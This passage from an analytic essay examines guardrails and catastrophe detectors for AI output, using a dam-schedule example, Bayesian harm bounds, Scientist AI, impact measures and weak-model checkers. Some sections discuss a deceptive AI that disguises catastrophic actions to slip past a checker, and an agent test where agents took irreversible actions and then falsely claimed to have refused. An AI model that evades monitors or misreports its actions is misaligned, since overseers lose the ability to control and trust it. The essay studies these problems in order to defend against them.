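If the true theory had a prior of 0.01 and the developers wanted 95% confidence, δ would be 0.05 and α would have to be below 0.0005. Both values of α in the example are too large. With a small enough α, a theory with a posterior of 1 in 2,000 could block the schedule on its own.

In return, the guarantee covers every action at every time. Unlike the bound Dalrymple and colleagues use as an illustration, it does not weaken with each step. The developers accept the 5% risk only once, because the bound can fail only if the true theory drops off the list. The bound limits only the probability of harm from each action, so harm can still add up over many actions.

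#### The price of a small α

Nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody knows its prior. Developers would have to assume a lower limit for that prior, and for realistic theories the limit could be tiny. One common kind of prior halves a theory's probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. A theory that takes 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, would then have a prior of around 10⁻³⁰, and α would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻³². Data can still remove theories that predict badly, but an alarming theory that fits the records would stay on the list almost indefinitely.

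Bengio and colleagues put overcaution first among their open problems. They note that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. One remedy they suggest is a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour for the agent to learn from.

Overcaution is a bigger problem for labeling outputs than for blocking them. A guardrail that blocks too many schedules withholds good advice, but it may still protect the town. A catastrophe detector that used the same bound would label many harmless outputs "catastrophic", and these false alarms would make an estimate of tail risk far too high.

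#### If no theory is right

Both results fail if the prior gives the true theory no weight. In the paper's example, a learner observes a fair coin but considers only two theories, each of which says the coin is biased. Suppose the first says it lands heads 70% of the time and the second says 30%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. After 100 fair tosses, a lead of ten heads is common, and it gives odds of about 4,800 to 1 for a false theory. As the tosses continue, the learner keeps switching between being nearly certain of one false theory and nearly certain of the other.

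In less evenly balanced cases, the posterior concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth. That may not help with catastrophes, since the theory that best predicts everyday lake levels could be badly wrong about a flood. And if every theory of Noppikoski assumes that the crew can reach the dam, no choice of α will reveal the danger of a washed-out road. A machine that generates thousands of theories is more likely to include one that accounts for the road than an engineer who writes a single model by hand, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

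### An experiment with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown average payouts. Each of the ten arms had a known set of up to ten features, and its average payout was the number of those features that appeared on a hidden list. Each of the 1,024 possible lists counted as a theory, and all had the same prior probability.

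The agent favoured arms with high expected rewards, but a reward above a certain limit made the machine explode and ended the episode. This was meant to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. Episodes lasted up to 25 steps, and ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared four ways to estimate the chance of an explosion:

- the harm probability of the theory with the largest product, as in the rule for independent data, although the data here were not independent;
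- the highest harm probability among the theories that α keeps on the list;
- the average over all theories, weighted by their posteriors;
- the true probability, taken from the correct theory, as a benchmark that no real system could use.

Each guardrail rejected an arm when its estimate exceeded a threshold. With α close to 0, the second guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward. It rarely rejected an arm when α was close to 1, and deaths were frequent. Taking more risk increased the reward up to a point, but at a threshold of 10%, early deaths began to reduce it. The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the second guardrail with a low α.

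Averaging led to no deaths at low thresholds and many at high ones. For intermediate values of α, the worst-plausible-theory rule performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than averaging. The experiment shows that α controls a trade-off between safety and reward, but it gives little reason to prefer the cautious rule to averaging.

Even the benchmark guardrail had many deaths when the threshold was 10%. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is

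1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93.

Knowing the correct theory does not help if the threshold allows too much risk per step. Keeping the total risk below 1% over 25 steps would require a per-step threshold of about 0.04%. A water company would likewise have to base its risk limit for each schedule on how many schedules it expects to adopt.

In a separate run, the researchers had the agent choose arms at random, without rejections or deaths, and compared the second guardrail's bound with the true risk. For larger values of α, the bound was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theory guarantees. But this good overall result came from the safer arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave a bound that was too low. This is a serious weakness, because the dangerous arms are the ones a guardrail must block. A small enough α would avoid it, but with 1,024 equally likely theories,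 the 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005.

The experiment also leaves out the main practical difficulty, which is obtaining the oracle, the system that supplies the posteriors and harm probabilities. With 1,024 theories, a computer can work out every posterior exactly, and the true theory is always among them. In a forum post also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, one of the paper's co-authors agrees that obtaining the oracle is the hard part. The post describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs", not a formal proof of safety.

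### How Scientist AI would judge statements about the world

LawZero's plan for building something close to that oracle is Scientist AI, a predictor trained to estimate what is true, with no reward for the effects of its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of it. The governments of Canada and Germany are providing C$300 million for LawZero's next phase, including computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

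#### Separating facts from claims

Most written knowledge consists of things people have said, some of them false. In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model trained on it would tend to repeat the claim. If the training data instead recorded who made the claim and when, each new example would teach the model more about the people who make it, without necessarily leading the model to treat the claim as true.

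LawZero calls this conversion contextualization. Direct measurements, computed results and proven statements go into the data as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. A gauge reading of the lake level would be a fact. "Gate 2 opens fully" would become "the contractor wrote in the September log that gate 2 opens fully".

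The system must then consider possible explanations for each recorded claim, including that the claim is true. The log entry might be there because the gate works, or because the contractor skipped the test and copied last year's entry. Later evidence, such as a jam or a run of identical entries, would shift the probabilities. An operator could then ask how likely the gate is to open, rather than what a contractor would write about it.

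#### Estimating the posterior

The predictor takes a statement y and a context x, and estimates the probability that y is true given x and the training data. The target is the posterior average over many causal models, each a program that specifies what causes what. Bengio and colleagues would start training from a random network instead of an existing language model, because their argument requires contextualized data from the beginning.

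A complete model of the valley would be too large to write out. The 2024 paper listed this as another open problem and suggested working with partial explanations, as people do when they think cautiously about what could go wrong. In the 2026 design, a second model called the Explainer proposes statements that might matter, such as "the access road floods" or "the foundation leaks at high water". The predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the system can average its answer over several sampled combinations of statements. People can inspect the statements behind an answer, whereas a black-box simulator gives them only a single number.

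But sampling can easily miss rare dangers. If the foundation flaw has a probability of 2% and the system draws 20 combinations, there is about a 67% chance that none of them include the flaw. If none do, the estimated risk would be around 0.001 instead of 0.011. The system could sample dangerous combinations more often and correct for this afterwards, as Angell and colleagues do with unsafe answers, but only if the Explainer has already proposed the flaw.

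A forecast can also change what it predicts. If the operators hear that the dam will probably fail, they may lower the lake, making failure unlikely. The predictor is therefore supposed to estimate how likely the dam is to fail if the system releases a particular forecast. The surrounding software then looks for a forecast that would still be right after its release. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such hypothetical cases accurately remains an open problem.

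LawZero requires consequence-invariant training, which never rewards or selects a candidate model for what its deployed predictions cause. The aim is to keep the predictor from learning to steer events so that its forecasts come true. The 2026 paper gives this requirement as a reason to believe an assumption behind its main theorem, which bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor.

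#### Abstaining when the excess risk is too high

The guardrail asks how much an answer would add to the risk of a harmful event H, which the designers describe in ordinary language, for example "the dam fails before next summer". It compares releasing the answer with saying nothing:

excess = max(0, log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld).

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). The system abstains if the excess, meaning the increase in the log-odds of failure from acting rather than abstaining, reaches a threshold. Suppose the old schedule has a failure risk of 0.0001 and stays in force if the system abstains. Moving to the new schedule, with its average risk of 0.011, gives an excess of about 4.7.

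When risks are small, the change in log-odds depends mainly on the ratio between them. A rise from one in a million to three in a million has an excess of 1.1, while a rise from 30% to 40% has an excess of only 0.44. A threshold of 1 would block the first and allow the second, although the second adds far more expected harm. The paper limits how extreme the probabilities can be, which would remove some tiny changes, but the rise from 30% to 40% would still pass. A designer who cares about the number of deaths would also need a limit on the absolute increase in risk.

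This guardrail uses the posterior average instead of the 2024 rule of acting on the worst plausible theory. The difference may be small when the limit on total risk is strict. If the limit were 1 in 100,000, a posterior of only 0.00002 on the foundation theory would raise the average to that limit. But averaging works only if the posteriors are roughly right. The 2024 rule still gives protection when a true theory has too little weight, as long as it stays on the list of plausible theories.

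Comparing each answer with abstention avoids one problem with absolute limits, since a new schedule that is safer than the old one has no excess and passes. But Bengio and colleagues assume that abstaining is safe, and say that cases where abstaining carries its own risks need separate analysis. Small increases can also add up, as they did at South Fork Dam. Ten answers, each with an excess just under 0.5, could together raise the odds of disaster almost 150-fold. The paper sets a second limit for the whole series of answers, but designers would have to check or assume that the individual decisions stay within it.

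### What the design leaves open

The guardrail's rule is exact, apart from the harmful event and the thresholds, which designers must choose. Much of the rest is a list of properties that a finished system should have. The paper describes contextualization "solely at the level of requirements", with no algorithm for carrying it out. It requires a training objective that reaches its minimum only at the posterior and is consequence-invariant, but does not supply a complete one. It also requires that

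- at least one of the candidate causal models is correct;
- the data become more informative about the true causes as they accumulate;
- the mechanisms behind future events also produced some past events.

Bengio and colleagues defend other assumptions with informal arguments. One of these assumptions is that a statement such as "gate 2 opens fully" keeps its ordinary meaning inside the predictor, even in fields where the training data contain few direct measurements. They propose testing this by checking, for instance, whether the predictor gives paraphrases and translations of a statement the same probability.

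Robert Worden of the Active Inference Institute objects to using a neural network for this job. In *AI and World Models* (2026), he argues that nobody can form a manageable theory of how billions of connection weights produce an answer, so passing one set of tests gives no assurance about other cases. He would build the world model with conventional software or symbolic AI. He also insists that it cover people's social and mental lives, because much of the harm from AI advice comes through them.

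A large random sample of tests gives evidence about similar cases, so Worden probably goes too far in saying that tests of a neural network support no conclusions beyond the cases tested. But his objection does apply to guarantees about rare disasters. The accuracy results in the 2026 paper show that the predictor approaches the posterior with enough computing power, but not how far off a particular trained network will be. To deal with this, the paper proposes using wider safety margins and abstaining more often. Worden's alternative would require somebody to write a reliable model of the repair crew, which Dalrymple and colleagues doubt is possible.

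More computing power also cannot add information that the data lack. Bengio argues that better estimates of the posterior require more computation but not unlimited data, so safety could improve as AI becomes more powerful. But the posterior itself may be wrong about the dam. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not establish whether a finite dataset contains enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. Their safety argument also excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and focuses on harms that require many coordinated errors. The reservoir disaster could follow from a single such mistake. If nothing in the records points to a flaw in the foundation, even a perfectly trained predictor could report a low risk and let the schedule through.

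## The case for judging outputs without simulating their effects

A predictor like LawZero's would be hard to build, and it could still miss the flaw in the dam's foundation. Some researchers therefore doubt that a formal world model is worth building. They would rather have people think directly about what could go wrong, or use simpler checks that do not simulate events at all. The main candidates for these checks are lists of permitted actions, limits on irreversible change, and review by a weaker AI model that the developers trust.

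### Doubts about formal world models

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that he likes formal verification and wants it among a range of safety methods. But he argues that people who prove an AI system safe relative to a world model still have the original problem and have "just moved it around a bit", because somebody has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would prefer that people spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing their worries and asking why each would or would not be a problem.

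At the water company, this might take five people one afternoon. One asks what happens if a gate sticks in a storm, another notices that the inspection now falls after the autumn rains begin, and the company keeps the September date. They would probably catch the problem, since dam engineers know to worry about stuck gates. They might not think of a radio link that closes on Saturdays, as at Noppikoski, but a formal model written by the same five people would probably omit it too.

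The people in the room are still predicting when they use experience and rough mental models to explain why something would be a problem, so Hatfield-Dodds's argument counts against the formal part of the proposal and not against prediction. The formal part mainly adds arithmetic. Discussion can establish that a wet October, an early storm and a stuck gate would be a bad combination, but not whether to expect it once in 5,000 years or once in 500,000, which matters if the limit is 1 failure in 100,000 years. As Hatfield-Dodds argues, though, the calculated figure is only as good as the estimates for the storm and the gate.

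Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their proposal, but he does not believe its main claims. In a comment beneath Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he objects that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of AI in general to show that it is important. He also thinks a real guarantee would make it pointless to monitor the system for surprises. That seems wrong, because the guarantee depends on a model, and operators would need monitoring to learn that the model had failed. His request for a demonstration project is harder to answer, and ARIA has since cancelled the larger trials on physical systems that might have provided one.

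Andrew Dickson (2024) argues more broadly in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs work on systems of symbols with complete rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no such rule sets. Engineers formally verified software on the Perseverance Mars lander, but they proved only that the code was free of certain internal faults, and nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

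His main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. He says that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and an entire human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of this kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation of the whole body would also need accurate starting data. Scientists at Google spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

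Dickson's example of misinformation is closer to the problem of downstream harm. A chatbot's answer could end up in a political speech, on social media or in an email to anyone, so the modeller does not know in advance whose minds to model. Even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context. Listing everything each person might do, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, would not help much, because the list would include believing the answer and passing it on.

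Defenders of the proposal reply that Dickson is attacking a more ambitious version of it. Agustin Martinez Suñe points out that a safety specification can limit the probability of harm, so the approach does not require a failure rate of zero. A commenter on Dickson's post adds that the proposals concerned narrower questions, such as whether a machine can make certain known pathogens, and that nobody proposed simulating whole human bodies. Ammann's test of whether a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell is similarly narrow.

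Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal and an earlier one with the physicist Max Tegmark, goes further in a comment beneath Ammann's response. He says they never meant a machine to work out which DNA sequences are safe. A group such as a biosafety board would list the safe sequences, and the proof would show that not even a powerful AI system could get the machine to make any other sequence.

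This is a good answer to the charge that the proof requires impossible biology. The critics also get much of what they want, because the machine no longer predicts anything about human bodies. The board makes those predictions instead, and Dickson's doubts about biology apply to its decisions. But the board has an easier job than a simulator would, because it can approve sequences with a long record of harmless use and leave out the rest without having to understand them.

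### Lists of permitted actions

A detector based on a permitted list recognises approved outputs and blocks everything else, so it does not need to recognise dangerous ones. Suppose the water company's list contains the schedules its engineers have approved, all of which include a September inspection. The assistant's schedule isn't on the list, so the detector blocks it without anyone having to think of a storm. A similar rule at South Fork Dam would have stopped the fish screen, at least until an engineer had looked at it.

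The same detector would block the variant schedule that lowers the lake in spring and cuts dam failures by two-thirds, along with every other improvement. An assistant that can only repeat approved schedules is not much more useful than the list of them. The list also gives poor labels for estimating tail risk. If "not on the list" counts as "catastrophic", the estimate mostly measures how often the assistant suggests something new.

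A more useful list would let the assistant combine approved parts. If the engineers approve ten lake levels for each month, the assistant could build 10¹² schedules for the year, too many to review one by one. But a combination of approved parts can be dangerous. A high lake in October may be acceptable after a September inspection, and a November inspection may be acceptable if the lake is low. A list that approves levels and dates separately would let the assistant combine the high October lake with the November inspection.

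The engineers can add a rule that forbids late inspections when the lake is high. But to think of that rule, they have to know what would happen if a gate stuck during an October storm. So they still predict consequences, but they do it earlier, when they write the list.

Dam engineers who draw up a list of permitted actions in advance can take months over it, study accidents at other dams, and finish before any AI system starts proposing schedules. But their approval depends on conditions at the time. If the storms begin to arrive in August, a September inspection is too late, yet it will stay on the list until someone checks. Robin Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules has both theoretical and practical limits. If that is right, it is a problem for permitted lists as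 well as for formal safety specifications.

### Limits on irreversible change and side effects

Another option is to allow unfamiliar actions as long as somebody can undo them. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools that AI agents can use into five classes by how far a person or agent could reverse their effects. They point out that permission to use a tool does not show whether its effects are reversible. For example, an agent may be allowed to post a public message, but deleting the message does not make its readers forget it. The classifier puts any tool it does not recognise in the least reversible class.

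A rule that requires human approval for certain actions interrupts a lot of harmless work. Waghmare and Sufi applied one version to records of 1,209 ordinary runs by an older Claude model, and it would have required approval 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run. The rule also has to be based on the action itself rather than the agent's account of it, because *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, found agents that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

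Deciding what counts as reversible takes judgment. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI model had suggested, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original list, and another 67 were stricter. This was not an independent test of accuracy. The reasons for the differences included whether outsiders might see a change before someone reversed it and who could repair it, both of which depend on what happens after the action.

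A limit on irreversibility would pass the dangerous reservoir schedule and flag a cautious one that lowers the lake before the storms. Operators can release stored water later, but they cannot put released water back. The company can also return the inspection to September at any time before September ends. The dangerous schedule becomes irreversible only when the lake is rising faster than the working gates can lower it, so finding out how long the operators have to change their minds would require predicting the storm.

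#### Impact measures

An impact measure gives a graded penalty for changing the world instead of a simple ban. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, designed one for AI agents that learn from rewards. At each step, the agent receives

reward − β × d,

where d measures how far the current state has moved from a baseline state and β sets the weight of the penalty. The aim is to discourage an agent from breaking a vase on its way across a room, without requiring the designer to list vases among the things it must not break.

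Their measure, relative reachability, counts the future states that an action puts out of reach:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0).

R(x, s) describes how easily the agent can get from x to s. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. Breaking a hundred vases then results in a larger penalty than breaking one, whereas a penalty based only on whether the agent can restore the starting state would be the same for both.

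Suppose the lake has ten possible levels and, ignoring rain, can only go down. The old schedule leaves it at level 6 and the new one at level 8. From level 8 the operators can reach every level they could reach from level 6, so the new schedule has a penalty of 0 when the old one is the baseline. If the new schedule were the baseline, the old one would have a penalty of 0.2, because it puts two of the ten levels out of reach. Like the simpler limit on irreversibility, this measure favours the fuller lake.

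Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar problem with delayed effects. To avoid some bad incentives, they compare the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at its last step. If that step put a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact in both states. When it later falls off the end, it would have fallen even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the agent is never penalized. They solve this by running both states forward, with the agent doing nothing more, and comparing what happens.

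These are rollouts, and Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that producing them requires a simulator or a model of the environment. For the reservoir, the rollouts would have to include the storm and the stuck gate. An impact measure that catches delayed harm therefore still needs a world model. It might remove the need for a safety specification, since nobody has to list the bad outcomes.

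Even that saving is doubtful. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant that is penalized for the total mass of its waste. It might use a process that produces a small amount of toxic waste instead of one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. To prevent this, designers have to specify which changes are bad, which is most of what a safety specification does. The weight β is also hard to set, because the agent does nothing if β is too high and does harm if it is too low, and the useful range in between may be very small.

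Doing nothing can also be an unsafe baseline. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI driver on a highway, which will probably crash if it stops acting. Similarly, if the baseline for a reservoir in a flood is that nobody touches the gates, almost anything the operators do to save the dam counts as a large impact.

### A weaker model as the checker

The Alignment Research Center's default plan for a catastrophe detector is to have a weaker AI system, which developers trust, examine each action that the stronger system suggests. The weaker system would have more time to think. It could also run its own experiments, question the stronger system to look for inconsistencies in its answers, and flag any part of the action that it did not understand.

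With more time, the checker could compare the reservoir schedule with the maintenance log line by line. It could ask why the inspection has moved to November, and the assistant would truthfully reply that the crew is free then. The schedule has no hidden purpose, which is what questioning is good at exposing. It would be better to ask what happens if a gate sticks in October, because the stronger system might then work out the danger itself. But the checker would have to suspect the danger already to ask that question.

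Experiments would help more. The checker could ask the crew to open each gate in September, which might well reveal the one that sticks. Opening the gates would also amount to the inspection that the schedule postpones. But the checker cannot create a storm, so to test the rest of the schedule it would have to use a flood model, which is a world model.

Flagging whatever the checker cannot interpret should work well for obscure machine code or an unfamiliar molecule. But every line of the reservoir schedule is easy to interpret, and only its consequences are unclear. If the checker flagged every schedule whose consequences it could not fully predict, it would flag nearly all of them, including the old one.

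The Center is most concerned about a deceptive system that deliberately chooses to cause a catastrophe, and the plan suits that danger. The Center argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for an AI system to take by chance. That is plausible for building a doomsday device, but less plausible for causing a dam to fail. Weakening South Fork Dam took no complex plan, and the people who did it were not trying to destroy it.

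#### A small chance of noticing, or none

For the Center's purposes, a small chance of detection is enough. Suppose a deceptive assistant proposes a disguised catastrophe once in 10,000 requests, and the checker detects 1 in 1,000 of them. The checker would then flag a real catastrophe about once in 10 million requests, which is probably too rare for ordinary testing to find. Good estimation methods could still distinguish this assistant from a benign one if false alarms were even rarer. The Center makes a similar point about a skilled burglar who tampers with a vault's sensors and might be caught only once in a trillion attempts.

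If the checker can never detect some kind of catastrophe, a deceptive system that knew this could cause only that kind and still look benign. The Center hopes to make an imperfect checker more robust through mechanistic anomaly detection, which is meant to distinguish actions that look harmless because they are from actions the stronger system chose to look harmless.

Giving the checker more time can raise a small chance of detecting the danger, but not a chance of zero. If it detects the danger in 1 reading out of 1,000, and the readings are independent, 1,000 readings give it about a 63% chance of detecting it at least once. More readings also produce more false alarms. If a single reading wrongly flags a harmless schedule 1 time in 10,000, 1,000 readings would flag about 10% of harmless schedules.

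Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, provide some evidence that weak checkers can restrain a stronger system. They had a Claude model write fixes for real software problems, sometimes with secret instructions to insert a security flaw. Several copies of a smaller Claude model scored each fix, and each copy saw only a few files from the project. The procedure penalised a fix according to how far its scores differed from those of a minimal, safe fix. After each choice, it adjusted the weight of the penalty, λ:

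new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target),

where loss is 1 if the chosen fix contained a flaw and 0 if not, target is the rate of flaws that the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The rate of flawed fixes stayed close to the target, although stricter targets left more of the software problems unsolved.

The flaws in this experiment were in the code, where a checker could see them, and the procedure received feedback after every choice on whether it had made a mistake. A water company might not discover its mistake until a dam failed. Until then, each year without a failure would count as zero loss and slightly weaken the penalty, so the system would be most permissive after thirty years without a flood. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

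A weaker model has no chance of catching the danger in the reservoir schedule if it only compares the lake levels with the licence. It might catch the danger by sometimes estimating what a stuck gate would do in a storm, but then it is making a prediction, however crude. It might also flag the schedule without predicting anything, because accident reports often mention postponed inspections. Relying on that association takes little compute and could save the town, but the model would also flag a harmless delay at a dam with new gates.

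## Whether judging distant harm requires a predictive model

A checker can be right about the reservoir schedule without making any forecast, so it matters what people mean when they say that a judge of distant harm needs a world model. They may be making any of these claims:

- The judge must carry information about consequences.
- The judge must contain a predictive model, in the sense that somebody could work out from its verdicts how likely one event is to lead to another.
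- The judge must run explicit rollouts before it answers.

A judge almost certainly needs information about consequences. If two schedules differ only in the inspection date and just one is dangerous, a judge cannot reliably tell which unless it contains some link between the date and the danger. A learned association or a list written by engineers would be enough.

A judge can contain a predictive model without running rollouts. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, distinguishes one-step predictors from simulators, which produce rollouts. A judge can also learn how risk develops without simulating anything in words. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail for AI agents that keeps a compact, learned "risk state" and updates it as the agent works, whereas other guardrails use a language model to look ahead.

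### Staying right when conditions change

Suppose the dam fails only if a very large storm comes while a gate is stuck, and the limit on the risk of failure is 1 in 1,000 per autumn. In one possible valley, the chance of such a storm is 1 in 100 and the chance of a stuck gate is 1 in 10,000. In another, these chances are reversed. The risk of failure is the product of the two chances, which is 1 in 1,000,000 in both valleys, so a judge that has only this product labels the schedule correctly in either one.

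Then an operator reports that the gate is already stuck. The risk is now 1 in 100 in the valley with frequent storms, which is over the limit, and 1 in 10,000 in the other valley, which is under it. To get both labels right, the judge has to know the chance of the storm separately.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a general version of this. The setting is a causal network, a kind of probabilistic causal model. An agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and the state of the world. Somebody then intervenes on the network, for example by jamming a gate, and tells the agent about the intervention. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

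If the agent decides optimally under every mixture of such interventions, its decisions determine the whole network behind its utility, including variables it never observes. The theorem excludes a negligible set of finely tuned networks. If the agent's regret is small, its decisions determine the network approximately, with errors roughly proportional to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal network is enough to make good decisions under these interventions.

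The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose somebody tells the judge that the gate will be stuck with probability q and will otherwise work. The risk of failure is then q times the chance of the storm. If the judge's label switches to "catastrophic" as q passes 10%, the chance of the storm must be

0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01.

Other interventions reveal the other probabilities in the same way.

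This theorem does apply to a judge that only labels. It assumes that the decision does not affect the environment, as in classification. A catastrophe detector whose labels go into an estimate of tail risk meets this assumption. A guardrail violates it because its verdict determines whether the company adopts the schedule. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases but do not prove it.

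The main weakness of this argument is that it assumes a judge that decides almost optimally under every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable. Few judges, if any, do this, and one that sees only familiar inspection schedules in an unchanging valley doesn't need to. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes requires less causal knowledge. This suggests the more modest rule that a judge needs causal knowledge of whatever might change. For example, an association between postponed inspections and accidents is enough only while the dams resemble those in the accident reports.

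Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have had a treatment with uncertain effects, and who cannot experiment on them. To keep assessing risks well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. A judge of an AI system's proposals is often in the same position, because a useful assistant will suggest things no operator has tried.

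### Agents that pursue long-term goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem about agents that act over many steps. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in, that the probabilities of moving between states never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that, for every goal made of up to n subgoals in sequence, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

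Anyone who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate P, the probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose an agent chooses a red or blue button before trying to open a gate 100 times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the gate sticks at most k times, and if it presses blue, it succeeds if the gate sticks more than k times. A competent agent presses the button with the better odds, so if it prefers blue for small values of k and switches to red at about 5, the gate sticks in roughly 5% of attempts.

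In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent can only partly see. The second extension matters for a dam, because nobody can see all of its foundation. For randomised agents, the estimate is less accurate and requires δ to be below one half.

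Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that always makes the best choice for its immediate goals whatever the value of a given transition probability, so that probability cannot be inferred from its choices. A world model is necessary only for goals that take several steps.

A catastrophe detector resembles these short-sighted agents in that it gives one label and stops, but its label concerns events months away. The theorem covers agents that steer their environment, so it does not settle whether such a detector needs a predictive model. However, the either-or proof needs only the agent's first choice, which amounts to a judgment about which long-run outcome is more likely. A judge that answered a wide range of such comparisons correctly would therefore reveal the same probabilities without taking any actions. A detector that only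 reports whether the total risk is over a limit need not contain those probabilities, as the example of the two valleys shows.

The theorem is also weakest for rare disasters. If P is 1 in 10,000 and the agent is perfect at goals with about 1,000 subgoals, the error bound is 0.00045, more than four times P. Reducing the bound to a tenth of P would take goals with about two million subgoals. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited horizons or occasional failures need not learn improbable transitions. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes permanent losses such as the deaths in the town below the dam.

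Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models from capable agents to check the safety of their plans. This would partly address the worry that a capable planner's knowledge is inaccessible inside a neural network. But the extraction only works if the agent pursues the goals it is given, which developers can't assume of a system they don't trust. It also gives the least information about rare events.

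Neither theorem shows that a judge must run rollouts. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent plans with it.

### Whether harm is undecidable

Some computer scientists argue that no judge of harm can be fully reliable, with or without a model. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) presents the best-known version of this argument. Suppose a procedure could always determine correctly, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. For any program T, we can write a new program that runs T harmlessly in isolation and then does something harmful if T finishes. The new program causes harm exactly when T finishes, so the procedure could determine whether any program finishes. That would solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do so.

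The argument is valid, but it rules out only a judge that handles every possible program, always answers and is never wrong. The reservoir schedule is twelve lake levels and a date, and a simulation of one autumn stops after about 2,200 hourly steps. When the output is a program, a judge can set a time limit and reject any program it has not settled by then. Developers can also require programs to be written in a form that a checker can analyze. With these restrictions, the judge rejects some harmless programs.

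Gumbau Mezquita (2026) tries to rule out these workarounds in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The argument starts from Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The paper then addresses the objection that real computers are finite. A safety property of one fixed, finite system is decidable, but checking it can take an impractical amount of computation, and no procedure can list all the safety statements that hold for every finite system.

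Gumbau Mezquita proves that when a system can rewrite itself, no general procedure can tell from its current safety certificate whether its next modification will preserve the certified property. On this account, having a second AI system supervise the first does not help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI system would itself be general and would need auditing too.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting certificate. That is too strong if it means that no particular self-modifying system could ever have one, because developers could build a system that adopts only modifications proven safe. The paper fairly counts such restrictions as a loss of generality, but many users would accept that loss.

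These results matter more for certifying AI systems than for judging their outputs. A company that updates its assistant may have to discard the old certificate, but a judge that examines each schedule after it is written doesn't need to predict what the assistant will write. The weather and the gates make the schedule hard to judge, and Rice's theorem is about neither. The point about computation does apply, because a flood model with 50 components that each either work or fail has about 10¹⁵ combinations to check. But a judge that estimates a probability can sample the combinations and accept some error.

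### Experiments with and without simulated outcomes

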